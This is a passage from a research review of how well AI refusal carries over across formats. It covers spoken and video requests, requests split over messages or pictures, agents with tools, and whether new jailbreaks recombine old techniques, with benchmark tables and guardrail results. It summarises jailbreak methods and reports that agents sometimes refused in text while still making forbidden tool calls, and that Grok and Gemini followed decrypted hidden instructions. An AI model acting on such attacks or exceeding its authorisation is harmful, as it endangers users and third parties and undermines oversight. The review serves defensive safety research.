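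| InteractiveOmni | Automatically developed strategies | 3.13 | none | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni | Request nested in formatted text | 3.37 | none | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

The scores are average StrongREJECT grades, not probabilities of an unsafe answer. The comparison is still fair because the second step of the proof holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including these grades.

Both drops for which the theorem gives a limit stay within it, and the one for persuasion comes close. But the theorem gives only the maximum difference, and the actual difference can be smaller. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the divergence for nested requests was 15 times that for automatically developed strategies, yet the drops were almost equal. A small divergence is therefore good evidence that the formats will behave alike, but a large one leaves open whether they will.

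The limits are also less certain than the proof makes them appear. Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence by compressing each internal state to 15 numbers and training a classifier to tell speech from text. Compression can hide differences between two distributions but cannot create them, so the true divergence may be higher. The four large estimates all lie between 3.13 and 3.40, which may be about as high as this method can go. Guaranteeing a difference no larger than the two points OpenAI found would require a divergence below 0.0008, one twenty-fifth of the lowest estimate in the table.

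Different measures of distance can give conflicting results for the same model. In *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025), the internal states for speech and text pointed in increasingly similar directions in the deeper layers, while the straight-line distance between them grew. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that four models answered less accurately in speech than in text, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the task. A forecaster who used only the angle between the states could therefore have expected the models to behave more similarly in speech and text than they did.

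### Why closeness can help or hurt

The theorem applies to refusals as well as attacks. If at most a share ε of typed requests get unsafe answers, then at most a share ε + √(d/2) of spoken requests do. If a text jailbreak succeeds at a rate of at least τ, its spoken version succeeds at a rate of at least τ − √(d/2). Chen and colleagues call the second result the "alignment curse" because the work that makes a model understand speech as well as text also makes it vulnerable to text jailbreaks read aloud.

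This seems to contradict the finding that models gave more unsafe answers when they represented images further from text, as measured by the Modality Integration Rate. The results differ because the two sets of requests had different effects in text. Most of the image tests used plain harmful requests, which the underlying language model usually refused, so distance from text could weaken that refusal. Chen and colleagues used jailbreaks that already worked in text, so distance could weaken the attack instead.

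Moving from text to speech can make a model either easier or harder to attack. In LLaMA-Omni, plain harmful requests that usually failed in text often worked in speech. Peng and colleagues plotted the model's internal states and found that spoken requests formed a single cluster, whether harmful or not, while harmful and harmless typed requests stayed separate. In InteractiveOmni, the jailbreaks tested lost about half to two thirds of their effect in speech, while plain harmful requests scored 0.07 in text and 0.09 in speech. A forecaster can therefore use distance from text to predict that behaviour may change, but not in which direction.

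Spoken jailbreaks can also be less effective because converting them to speech damages them. Chen and colleagues think this happened to the nested requests, which depend on punctuation and line breaks. OpenAI had warned of this problem with synthetic speech. More capable models were less affected. GPT-4o's audio version scored 0.80 on typed nested requests and 0.69 on spoken ones, while for persuasion it scored 0.75 typed and 0.74 spoken.

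### Training on text and testing on speech

All these comparisons use finished models, whose safety training may have included speech. A more direct test is to add safety training in text alone and check whether the model also becomes safer in other formats. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Omni-SafetyBench* with MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open omni-model with weak safety training. They trained separate copies on four existing datasets, two with text only and two with text and images. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer, counting only requests that the model understood.

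| Safety training added | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text only) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text only) | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard (text and images) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL (text and images) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

Refusal learned in text carried over only partly to speech. Training on the better of the two text datasets cut harmful answers by 63% in text, 46% in speech and 35% in images. This ordering fits the idea that speech is closer to text than images are, though it comes from one model.

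Both image datasets worked better on speech than either text dataset, although neither image dataset contained any speech. Training on images may have taught the model to look for harm beyond the typed words, but the datasets also differ in content and quality, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Video and the missing words

Video tests show how much refusal depends on harmful words. In *Video-SafetyBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 1,132 ten-second clips and paired each with two written requests. One states the harmful aim openly. The other replaces the harmful phrase with a neutral reference to the video, so it is harmful only in combination with the clip. They gave all 2,264 pairs to 24 models and used a judge that agreed with human raters 91% of the time. The table gives success rates for six models and the average for all 24.

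| Model | Harmful wording | Harmless wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8% | 19.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 67.0% | 79.9% |
| Average of 24 models | 39.1% | 67.2% |

Every model in the table was less safe when the same video came with harmless wording instead of harmful wording. Larger models were no safer. With harmless wording, the success rate rose slightly, from 68.7% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL to 74.0% for the largest. The type of harm also made a large difference. With harmful wording, requests about violent crime succeeded 17.4% of the time, while requests for specialised advice succeeded 73.7% of the time.

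Poor understanding of the video probably doesn't explain why models fail on the harmless wording. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with six open models of seven to nine billion parameters and 5,020 videos from three benchmarks. Switching from harmful to harmless wording again raised the attack success rate, from 35.8% to 48.3%, and lowered the refusal rate from 53.1% to 14.2%. Each model described the content of the videos with at least 81% accuracy, and the models that described it best were not reliably safer.

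The researchers then measured a refusal signal inside the models, much as Aziz and colleagues had done for harmfulness. In all six models, a harmful text request produced a stronger signal than a harmful video with harmless wording. When the researchers instructed the models to describe any harm in the video before deciding whether to answer, the average attack success rate fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. The models could evidently use the content of the videos. However, indiscriminate refusal could also produce such a large drop, so the instruction should be tested on harmless videos too.

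### Do the models understand what they are refusing?

A model can describe a video accurately without recognising that a request about it is dangerous. In *Safety for Whom?* (October 2026), Han, Jeon and colleagues tested these two abilities separately for wearable assistants, such as smart glasses that film what the wearer sees. They built 2,902 harmful requests around short first-person videos and converted the requests to speech. They counted both an explicit no and a safe answer that withheld the dangerous help as refusals.

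They also asked each model what the user intended to do and what harm could result, including who would suffer it and how. They counted a model as understanding a request if it identified the intended action and scored at least three out of five on the harm. Their published shares for nine models give the following rates.

| Model | Requests understood | Refused when understood | Refused when not understood |
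|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31% | 23% | 9% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 40% | 42% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47% | 30% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48% | 63% | 30% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 51% | 30% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 88% | 65% |

Across all nine models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests the model understood and 24.4% for those it didn't. Without Meta's Muse Spark, the first figure drops to about 40%. Understanding a request makes every model more likely to refuse it, but the effect ranges from almost nothing in Baichuan to well over a doubling of the refusal rate in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

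These rates split the "does not refuse" part of the three-probability account by whether the model understood the request. Seven open models mostly failed by answering harmful requests they had not understood. Gemini more often answered requests whose danger it had correctly described. *VoxSafeBench* reports something similar in speech, where Gemini 3 Flash labelled most English single-message attacks as unsafe but refused few of them, so better understanding alone would not fix this kind of failure.

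Qwen2.5-Omni's results also depended heavily on the choice of requests. It failed to refuse less than 1% of the spoken requests in the study of emotional voices, but the 7B version failed to refuse about 77% of those in the wearable test. Both tests used speech, but for the wearable test Han and colleagues added video and wrote requests that could come up in daily life, many of which sound less obviously malicious. A forecast based on blunt requests read aloud would have missed almost all of this risk.

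Models were worst at recognising danger to the wearer. Gemini understood 84% of the requests that endangered another person in view but only 47% of those that endangered the wearer. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was also no more cautious when the speaker sounded like a child.

### Would image and speech results have forecast video?

The direction of the video results could have been predicted from earlier image results. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 image benchmark that paired harmless wording with harmful pictures. They also varied the number of frames the models received from each video and found that a single frame was enough to produce most of the failures. With harmless wording, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded 66.9% of the time with one frame and 77.2% with 64. Across the four models they compared, video raised the success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points over a single image.

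The size of the video gap was harder to predict, because the forecast would have depended on which image test the forecaster chose. Across four image benchmarks, attacks on the same Qwen model succeeded at rates from 11.6% on HADES to 66.9% on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 74.0% on the videos with harmless wording. The best predictor would have been a test using a still frame with the same request, which a developer can run before adding video.

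Speech results would have been a poor guide to refusal on video, because they mostly came from requests that stated the harm in words. High refusal rates on those requests are little help in predicting how a model will respond to a clip in which the harm is only visible. A forecaster could instead have checked whether the harmful words remain after the change of format. This test would have predicted small gaps for plain speech, where someone reads the typed request aloud, and large gaps for video that replaces the harmful words and leaves only harmless wording. The test can fail when a model handles speech badly, as it did with LLaMA-Omni.

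Combinations of formats are harder still. Pan and colleagues turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, from plain text to video with speech, and tested 11 omni-models. They first checked whether a model could describe each input, then scored its safety only on the inputs it understood. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for five of the models.

| Model | One kind of input | Two kinds | Picture or video with speech and text |
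|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 25.6 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 |

A score that combines harmful answers with refusals got worse in all 11 models as they received more kinds of input at once. This supports a general forecast that combinations will be less safe, but results for single inputs are a poor guide to which models will get worse the most. The rank correlation between the rates for one kind of input and for all three is only about 0.38. VITA-1.5, for example, had one of the lowest rates on single inputs but was among the models that got much worse. Results from an older model would also have been an unreliable guide, since Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to combined inputs more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

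Both Gemini 2.5 models were weakest when requests combined text with speech over background noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 50.8% of the requests of this kind that it understood. OpenAI had said in 2024 that its own test left out background noise. That disclosure would have been a better guide to this failure than the score of 0.93.

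## Do conversation structure and agent tasks open gaps of the same kind?

Ciphers, translation, images and speech all change the symbols or signals that carry a request. A user can also open a format gap by keeping the words and changing only how they are arranged, for instance by splitting one long message into several short ones or spreading a sentence over several pictures. AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as databases and web browsers, are a harder case because the harm lies in what they do as well as what they write.

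### The same request in different structures

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, built sets of harmful requests that differ only in structure. Suppose M is a change of structure that turns each request x into an equivalent request M(x). They call a model safe across that change if, for every pair,

response to x is safe ⇒ response to M(x) is safe

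The two requests must have the same meaning and be equally harmful. This rules out role play, because it adds a story. It also rules out some of Wei and colleagues' examples of mismatched generalization, such as asking for text in the style of a particular website.

For conversations, the researchers took 4,136 harmful instructions and disguised the revealing words in each. They sent each disguised text either as one message or split across several, and asked for the reply in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil. For images, they presented 500 harmful instructions as typed text, as one picture of the text, and as several pictures that each showed part of it, with translated versions of each. Souly and colleagues' graded judge scored the answers, and any score above zero counted as a success, which is a lenient threshold but was the same for every structure.

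Matched pairs like these make a cleaner test than a comparison of unrelated attacks. Two attacks from different papers usually differ in their requests, their disguises and the number of tries they allow, so a difference in success could come from any of these. Pairs also reveal disagreements that averages hide. If b is the share of requests that succeed only when split up and c is the share that succeed only when whole, then

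difference in success rates = b − c

share of requests with inconsistent results = b + c

A model could have equal success rates in both structures and still fail on entirely different requests in each.

On average, 21.0% of single-message attacks and 24.1% of attacks split across several messages succeeded. Despite these similar averages, half of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus depended on the structure, with 41.7% working only when split and 8.3% only when whole. This sample may be tiny, since 5 and 1 out of 12 successful attacks would give those percentages. The two averages match Gibbs and colleagues' results for single and multiple messages, so they probably come from the same data.

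Results were more mixed in the larger experiment with different reply languages. On average across the published rates for five models, splitting the request raised the success rate slightly for replies in cipher (from 33% to 36%), but lowered it for replies in Welsh (from 52% to 26%) and Tamil (from 26% to 15%). A forecast that split requests are more dangerous would have been wrong for two of the three reply formats. The pairs aren't perfectly matched here either, because the model's reply to each message becomes part of the conversation.

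The next table gives success rates for the typed requests and for plain pictures of the English text.

| Model | English text | Welsh text | Tamil text | One picture | Several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 6% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 24% | 8% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 18% | 28% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 30% |
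| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 26% |

Five of the six models were much less safe when a request was spread over several pictures than when it was typed in English, while GPT-4o mini was safer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request in a single picture but answered a quarter of those spread over several, so its refusal had carried over to single pictures but not fully to several. Gemini 1.5 Flash was weakest on single pictures. The translated rates have standard errors of up to six points, so small differences in those columns mean little. When the text inside the pictures was translated, models understood only 2.8% of the requests.

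### Turning the structure back into plain English

Since these models refused most harmful requests in typed English, Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that converts every input to that form. A model rewrites the input as a plain English instruction, without answering it, and the assistant then responds to the rewritten instruction. If the assistant refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the assistant answers the original input.

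They tested the guardrail on GPT-4o with the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against that model, and compared the guardrail with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia product.

| System | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 6% | 17% |
| Rewriting check alone | 14% | 6% |

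The last row shows how the system works. A harmful request succeeds only if it gets past the rewriting check and GPT-4o then answers the original. If the check and GPT-4o failed independently, 0.14 × 0.44, or 6%, of harmful requests would succeed. A harmless request fails if either refuses it, which would happen to 1 − (0.94 × 0.87), or 18%, of harmless requests. Both figures are close to the measured ones, so GPT-4o itself still refused some requests that passed the check.

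The 6% applies to one model and two attacks, not to conversation splitting or translated text. The method also needs a rewriting model that understands the input at least as well as the assistant does, and a harmless request takes three model calls instead of one. The result still helps explain why the attacks worked. GPT-4o could usually recover the meaning of these pictures and would refuse the same content as text, but it did not connect the meaning it recovered to the refusal.

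### When the model acts instead of answering

Refusal might fail in a similar way when a model has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in three versions: an ordinary chat, a chat in which the model could call tools (to transfer money or change a grade, for example), and the same with added pressure. Fixed rules, not a judge model, decided whether a call was unsafe. Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

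divergence = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) ÷ (refused in chat)

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary wording | Divergence, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Refusal rates in chat were a poor predictor of behaviour with tools. Qwen3 and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen3's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Command R's low divergence doesn't show that it used tools safely, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

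Gupta and colleagues' pairs are less closely matched than those of Broomfield and colleagues. The chat version never mentions tools, while the tool versions name specific ones, so the wording changed along with the tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools.

Aziz and colleagues had restored many refusals in low-resource languages by strengthening a harmfulness signal inside the model. Gupta and colleagues looked for a common cause and found that a similar signal was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools. But setting it back to its level in chat removed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma, it removed 90%, almost always because the model stopped calling tools. The calls that the models still made were unsafe at least 80% of the time. A weakened refusal signal seems to be part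 of the problem, as it is for languages, but most of the failure has another cause.

Larger commercial models have the problem too. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and all six sometimes refused in writing while making the forbidden tool call in the same run. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. Refusing in writing and refraining from a tool call are evidently at least partly separate behaviours. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that models which followed the rules in text broke them in simulated financial transactions.

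*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that harmful actions differ fundamentally from harmful content. Instructions for building a bomb are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them. Whether a bank transfer is harmful depends on what the account holder has authorised, which the model may not be able to tell from its input. The paper concludes that developers should limit an agent's permissions from outside instead of training it to refuse.

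This argument goes too far in explaining the failures above, because models do respond to rules they can read. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, adding safety reminders to the instructions cut Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, though Qwen3's fell only from 63% to 39%. Still, the argument is right that the idea of a format gap has a limit. Two equivalent requests should get the same refusal, but the right action for an agent can change with its task and permissions.

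### Is safety harder to carry over to new tasks?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this dependence on the task makes safe behaviour harder to learn. For example, a drone that has learned to fly to some places may have to fly to new ones. Two neighbouring destinations need almost the same route if the drone ignores obstacles, but the routes may differ completely if it must avoid a building between them. Because a small change in the task can then require a large change in behaviour, examples from one task are a worse guide to the next.

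They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, in which a system's state x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

Here u is the agent's action and w is an outside disturbance. The task is a matrix Q that sets how costly each deviation of the state is, and another matrix, R, sets the cost of acting. For each task there is a best rule K(Q) for choosing actions. One version of the rule, K_unsafe, makes no allowance for the worst disturbances, and the other, K_safe, guards against them. The *Lipschitz constant* measures how sharply a rule can change between similar tasks:

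Lip(K) = largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

Under certain technical conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ [ α³ / ( ‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖) ) ] × Lip(K_unsafe)

where α, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the matrices line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the factor in brackets is 1/(6‖A‖). For ‖A‖ = 0.05 it is 3.3, so the safe rule must be at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. For ‖A‖ = 0.2 it is 0.83, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe rule is the more sensitive one. In numerical tests the safe rule was consistently more sensitive anyway, even when the conditions of the proof did not hold.

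The experiments trained agents to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. In the first experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated quadcopter to a target. One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions and another prepared for strong pushes from outside. In the second experiment, a small Llama model trained to copy GPT-5.2 used a simulated web browser to work in a customer database. The safe teacher's rules included telling users before saving their personal information and warning them about invalid email addresses. The table gives the average difference between the agent's behaviour and its teacher's, in units comparable only within each experiment.

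| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer database | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer database | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

In the database, the agent's error on new tasks rose by about 7% when it copied the teacher that ignored safety, and by 57% when it copied the safe one. The error measures how far the agent departed from its teacher, so it doesn't show how often the agent did something dangerous. Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation learning, and the language model had just one billion parameters.

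A November 2026 experiment with a different training method is more encouraging. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5 4B by trial and error on tasks where breaking a stated rule paid off, such as exceeding an authorised allowance of computing requests. One copy learned from the task reward alone. Another lost a point whenever it broke a rule:

reward = task reward − 1 × (1 if any rule was broken, otherwise 0)

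The penalty's effect carried over to reworded permissions, to allowances set per account instead of overall, and to a different kind of task, in which the rules for evidence and approval changed partway through. On 32 new tasks of that kind, the copy trained on reward alone finished the job without breaking a rule in 53.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1% for the copy trained with the penalty. When tasks of this kind were set in areas such as warehouses and financial settlement, the penalty raised that rate by 12.5 to 50 percentage points.

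Comparing the copy trained with the penalty to the copy trained on reward alone somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, because training on reward alone had taught the second copy to break rules. On one set of tasks with restricted permissions, the original model finished safely 72.9% of the time, the copy trained on reward alone 25.0%, and the copy trained with the penalty 91.7%. The penalty-trained copy's rate was therefore about 67 points above the reward-only copy's but about 19 points above the original model's.

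In two other studies, the benefits of safety training for agents also extended beyond the training data. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) taught agents to check each plan before acting, which halved one model's score for harmful tasks on tests unlike its training data. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that two small models trained in its simulated environments also became more secure on an independent test and against unfamiliar attacks.

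Slutzky and colleagues claim only that safety carries over less well than ability, so these results don't refute them, and Shen's hardest cases fit the claim. When an approval itself created new obligations, the copy trained with the penalty still did 99.8% of the work, but its safety carried over only partly. It finished safely in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 27.1% for the other copy. Shen's tasks may also be easier than real work, because they state the rules explicitly and always leave a safe way to finish. When forecasting how a model will handle new tasks, a good safety score on familiar tasks should count for less than a good performance score on them.

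### What a feature list reveals

Tools can also change which formats a model can read. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) and Paganini's *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (2026) describe August reports that xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini used their own tools to decrypt hidden text. According to the reports, the models then followed the instructions in that text, which safety filters had missed.

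A language model cannot decrypt modern encryption just by reading it, so a reading test without tools would have ruled this format out. Once the model can run code, its chance of understanding the text rises from almost zero to almost one without retraining. Developers who postpone testing an unreadable format until the next model should therefore also repeat the reading test whenever they add a tool, with that tool switched on.

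Several of these gaps were predictable from a product's feature list before anyone attacked them. If a product accepts several images in one message, a user can spread a request across them, which weakened refusal in five of the six models that Broomfield and colleagues tested. In 2024, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) let users fill a prompt with a very large number of examples, which earlier products had no room for. If a model has access to tools, a refused request may return as an action, and if one of those tools runs code, the model can read whatever the code can decode.

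A list of the input formats a model accepts can suggest which attacks to test, but not how well they will work. Such a list would have suggested testing split conversations from the first chatbots onward, but it wouldn't have shown that splitting helps attackers with some reply languages and hinders them with others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both accepted multiple images, yet attacks using them succeeded 37% of the time on one model and 2% on the other. An agent's list of tools is even less informative, because the danger depends on the permissions in each task.

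## Are new attacks recombinations of old ones?

Testers can use a product's feature list to see where an attack might enter, but not what it will look like. Past attacks may be a better guide to that. If attackers mostly recombine old techniques, a developer who collects those techniques already has most of the parts of future attacks.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used two years of published attacks to test the hypothesis that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from earlier ones.

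### A dictionary of techniques

According to the *Adversarial Déjà Vu* project page, an automated pipeline extracted 16,901 techniques from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. Many overlapped. For example, attacks from different papers present a request as academic work. The researchers compressed the collection into a "dictionary" of about 397 elements, and a language model wrote a description of each.

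The compression relies on sparse dictionary learning, a method from signal processing. It represents each item as a list of numbers, x, and looks for a set of elements, D, such that adding up a few of them gives a close copy of any item. One common version is

minimise ‖x₁ − D r₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ − D rₙ‖², with at most s non-zero weights in each rᵢ

where rᵢ lists how much of each element goes into the copy of item i. A large enough dictionary could copy anything if it used all its elements at once, so a close copy is only informative when s is small.

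As a toy example, suppose that four numbers describe an attack: how much it disguises the wording, how much it relies on a story, how far it spreads the request over several messages, and how much it relies on tone of voice. Suppose also that the old attacks produced three elements:

disguise = (1, 0, 0, 0)

story = (0, 1, 0, 0)

several messages = (0, 0, 1, 0)

A new attack at (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) is a recombination because it equals 0.8 × disguise + 0.6 × several messages. Another at (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) relies partly on tone of voice, which none of the old elements contains. The closest combination of old elements is 0.8 × disguise, which leaves a squared error of 0.6², or 0.36. A remaining error like this is a sign that an attack contains something new.

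Dabas and colleagues built their dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to rebuild the techniques in later ones. Each later technique needed only five to seven dictionary elements on average. The project page gives a compression ratio of about 35 to 1, but dividing 16,901 techniques by 397 elements gives 43, probably because only the earlier techniques went into the dictionary. That would leave about 3,000 later ones for the test.

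The researchers also scored how well the old elements explained the unseen techniques. The score rose as they added more attacks to the dictionary, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, which they interpret as diminishing novelty. The project page doesn't give the scale, so the levelling off is more informative than the score itself. If a higher score was possible, the old attacks didn't account for whatever remained unexplained, which could be either noise in the scoring or the part of the techniques that was new.

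### Rebuilding an attack and predicting it

The rebuilding test identifies the old elements in a new technique once that technique is known. A forecaster in August 2024 would have had those elements but not their weights. Similarly, last year's dictionary contains the words used in nearly every sentence published this year, but nobody could have used it to predict those sentences.

There are about 80 billion ways to choose five elements from 397, and about 290 trillion ways to choose seven, without counting differences in order or wording. A forecast that the next attack will be one of these combinations is nearly certain to be right, but it doesn't help a tester choose which ones to test.

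Dabas and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence because it didn't require breaking the later attacks into elements first. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, on many combinations of dictionary elements instead of on complete attacks. The models became more robust to unseen attacks, including some spread over several messages, and still seldom refused harmless requests. The trained open model resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini and mistakenly refused requests about as often. Covering more techniques improved robustness, as did adding more data, and resisting complicated attacks required training on combinations of several elements.

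If later attacks had little in common with earlier ones, this training should have helped much less. General wariness could also have made the models safer, but then they would probably have refused more harmless requests too. The experiment supports the claim that attacks share parts, but it doesn't identify which combination will succeed next, and the method needs a stock of known attacks.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) also tested a detector on later attacks, using jailbreaks from ordinary users. The dataset contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and the detector was trained on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so most later jailbreaks were evidently similar enough to early ones for it to recognise. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, without new human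 labels, reduced the misses from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests.

This continuity may partly reflect how the data was collected. Piet and colleagues drew some of the jailbreaks from a website in proportion to their popularity, so popular old ones could reappear in later months. They also limited the dataset to general-purpose, human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message. Computer-optimised strings were too different from these for the retrained detector to catch reliably. A separate monitor tested whether suspicious prompts made a model answer questions known to be harmful, and it caught some of the attacks the detector missed.

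### What the descriptions leave out

A dictionary can also make attacks look more alike than they are. In the toy example, leaving out the fourth number would turn the attack that relies on tone of voice into (0.8, 0, 0), which the old elements could reproduce exactly. Descriptions written by a language model could have the same effect if they omit an attack's unusual features. "Hides the harmful words" describes a cipher, a picture of text and a request spread over several pictures equally well, but Broomfield and colleagues found that a model can refuse reliably in one of these formats and not in another.

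Dabas and colleagues publish examples of unseen techniques alongside the closest dictionary elements and their weights, so readers can judge some matches for themselves. Human labels provide a more independent check. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian language model and labelled the 1,364 conversations by hand. They sorted the techniques into seven families, drawing on earlier research, and found that attackers often combined them. Reuse therefore isn't just a product of how a language model words its descriptions. However, the researchers had refined their categories using the same conversations, so a fairly good fit was expected.

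The labels also have some practical value. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a rise in detection from 65.9% to 78.0% when Giarrusso and colleagues gave their automated judge the list of techniques. The list helps with recognising an attack once it arrives, which is easier than predicting it.

New modalities are a harder test of the hypothesis, because the dictionary consists mostly of textual tactics. Both models that Dabas and colleagues trained accept only text. Their results on attacks spread over several messages show that the training carries over to a different conversation structure, but they are not evidence about images or sound.

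Some attacks in a new modality are still recombinations in a useful sense. For instance, Chen and colleagues' persuasion jailbreaks were almost as effective on Qwen2.5-Omni when read aloud as in text. A forecaster could have found the jailbreak in a dictionary of text attacks and speech in the product's feature list. But that dictionary would have been little help in predicting requests whose danger is clear only from another voice in the background.

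### When combinations beat their parts

Attackers combine techniques. Zhu and colleagues drew their jailbreaks partly from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and from government institutes, and some of the jailbreaks combined several methods. Testers need to know whether a combination can succeed when each of its parts would fail alone.

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa reported combining three known attack techniques against gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model. One technique alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three together succeeded 71.4%. If each technique had independently worked 14.3% of the time, at least one would have worked in 37% of cases, so combining them appears to do more than give the attacker three chances.

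The experiment is too small to settle the matter. It used 70 requests in seven categories of harm, and the paper's breakdown presents the two rates as one category in seven and five in seven. If each category counts as one observation, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Shida and colleagues also give a separate result for only one of their three techniques, so one of the other two may account for most of the effect. One pair of techniques succeeded as often as all three together. The researchers suggest that the extra tasks overload the model's safety reasoning, but they did not measure any such load.

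A much larger study, *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026), found that most combinations don't help. It combined 12 simple techniques into all 132 ordered pairs, applied each pair to 520 harmful requests, and tested the results on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek model. A pair counted as a success if it worked more often than either technique alone and both techniques remained recognisable in the final request. Only 5% to 14% of the pairs succeeded, depending on the model, and none improved consistently on all three. The most effective single technique, a fictional setting, worked 47% to 70% of the time alone and usually less often in a pair.

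Part of this interference came from how Bugnot and colleagues built the pairs. A language model rewrote each request once for each technique, and when the first rewrite changed the characters or encoding, it often prevented the second from leaving a recognisable trace. A careful attacker could avoid that. The researchers also tested the attacks on old models, partly because weak attacks would still sometimes work on them.

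In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of 67 known attack parts, mostly from public sources, on recent commercial models. The parts can form more than 100 million valid variants, even with at most one change of encoding, language or medium in each. The researchers tested 1,000 random variants and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, using requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The table shows how many were "universal", meaning they worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas.

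| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert variants |
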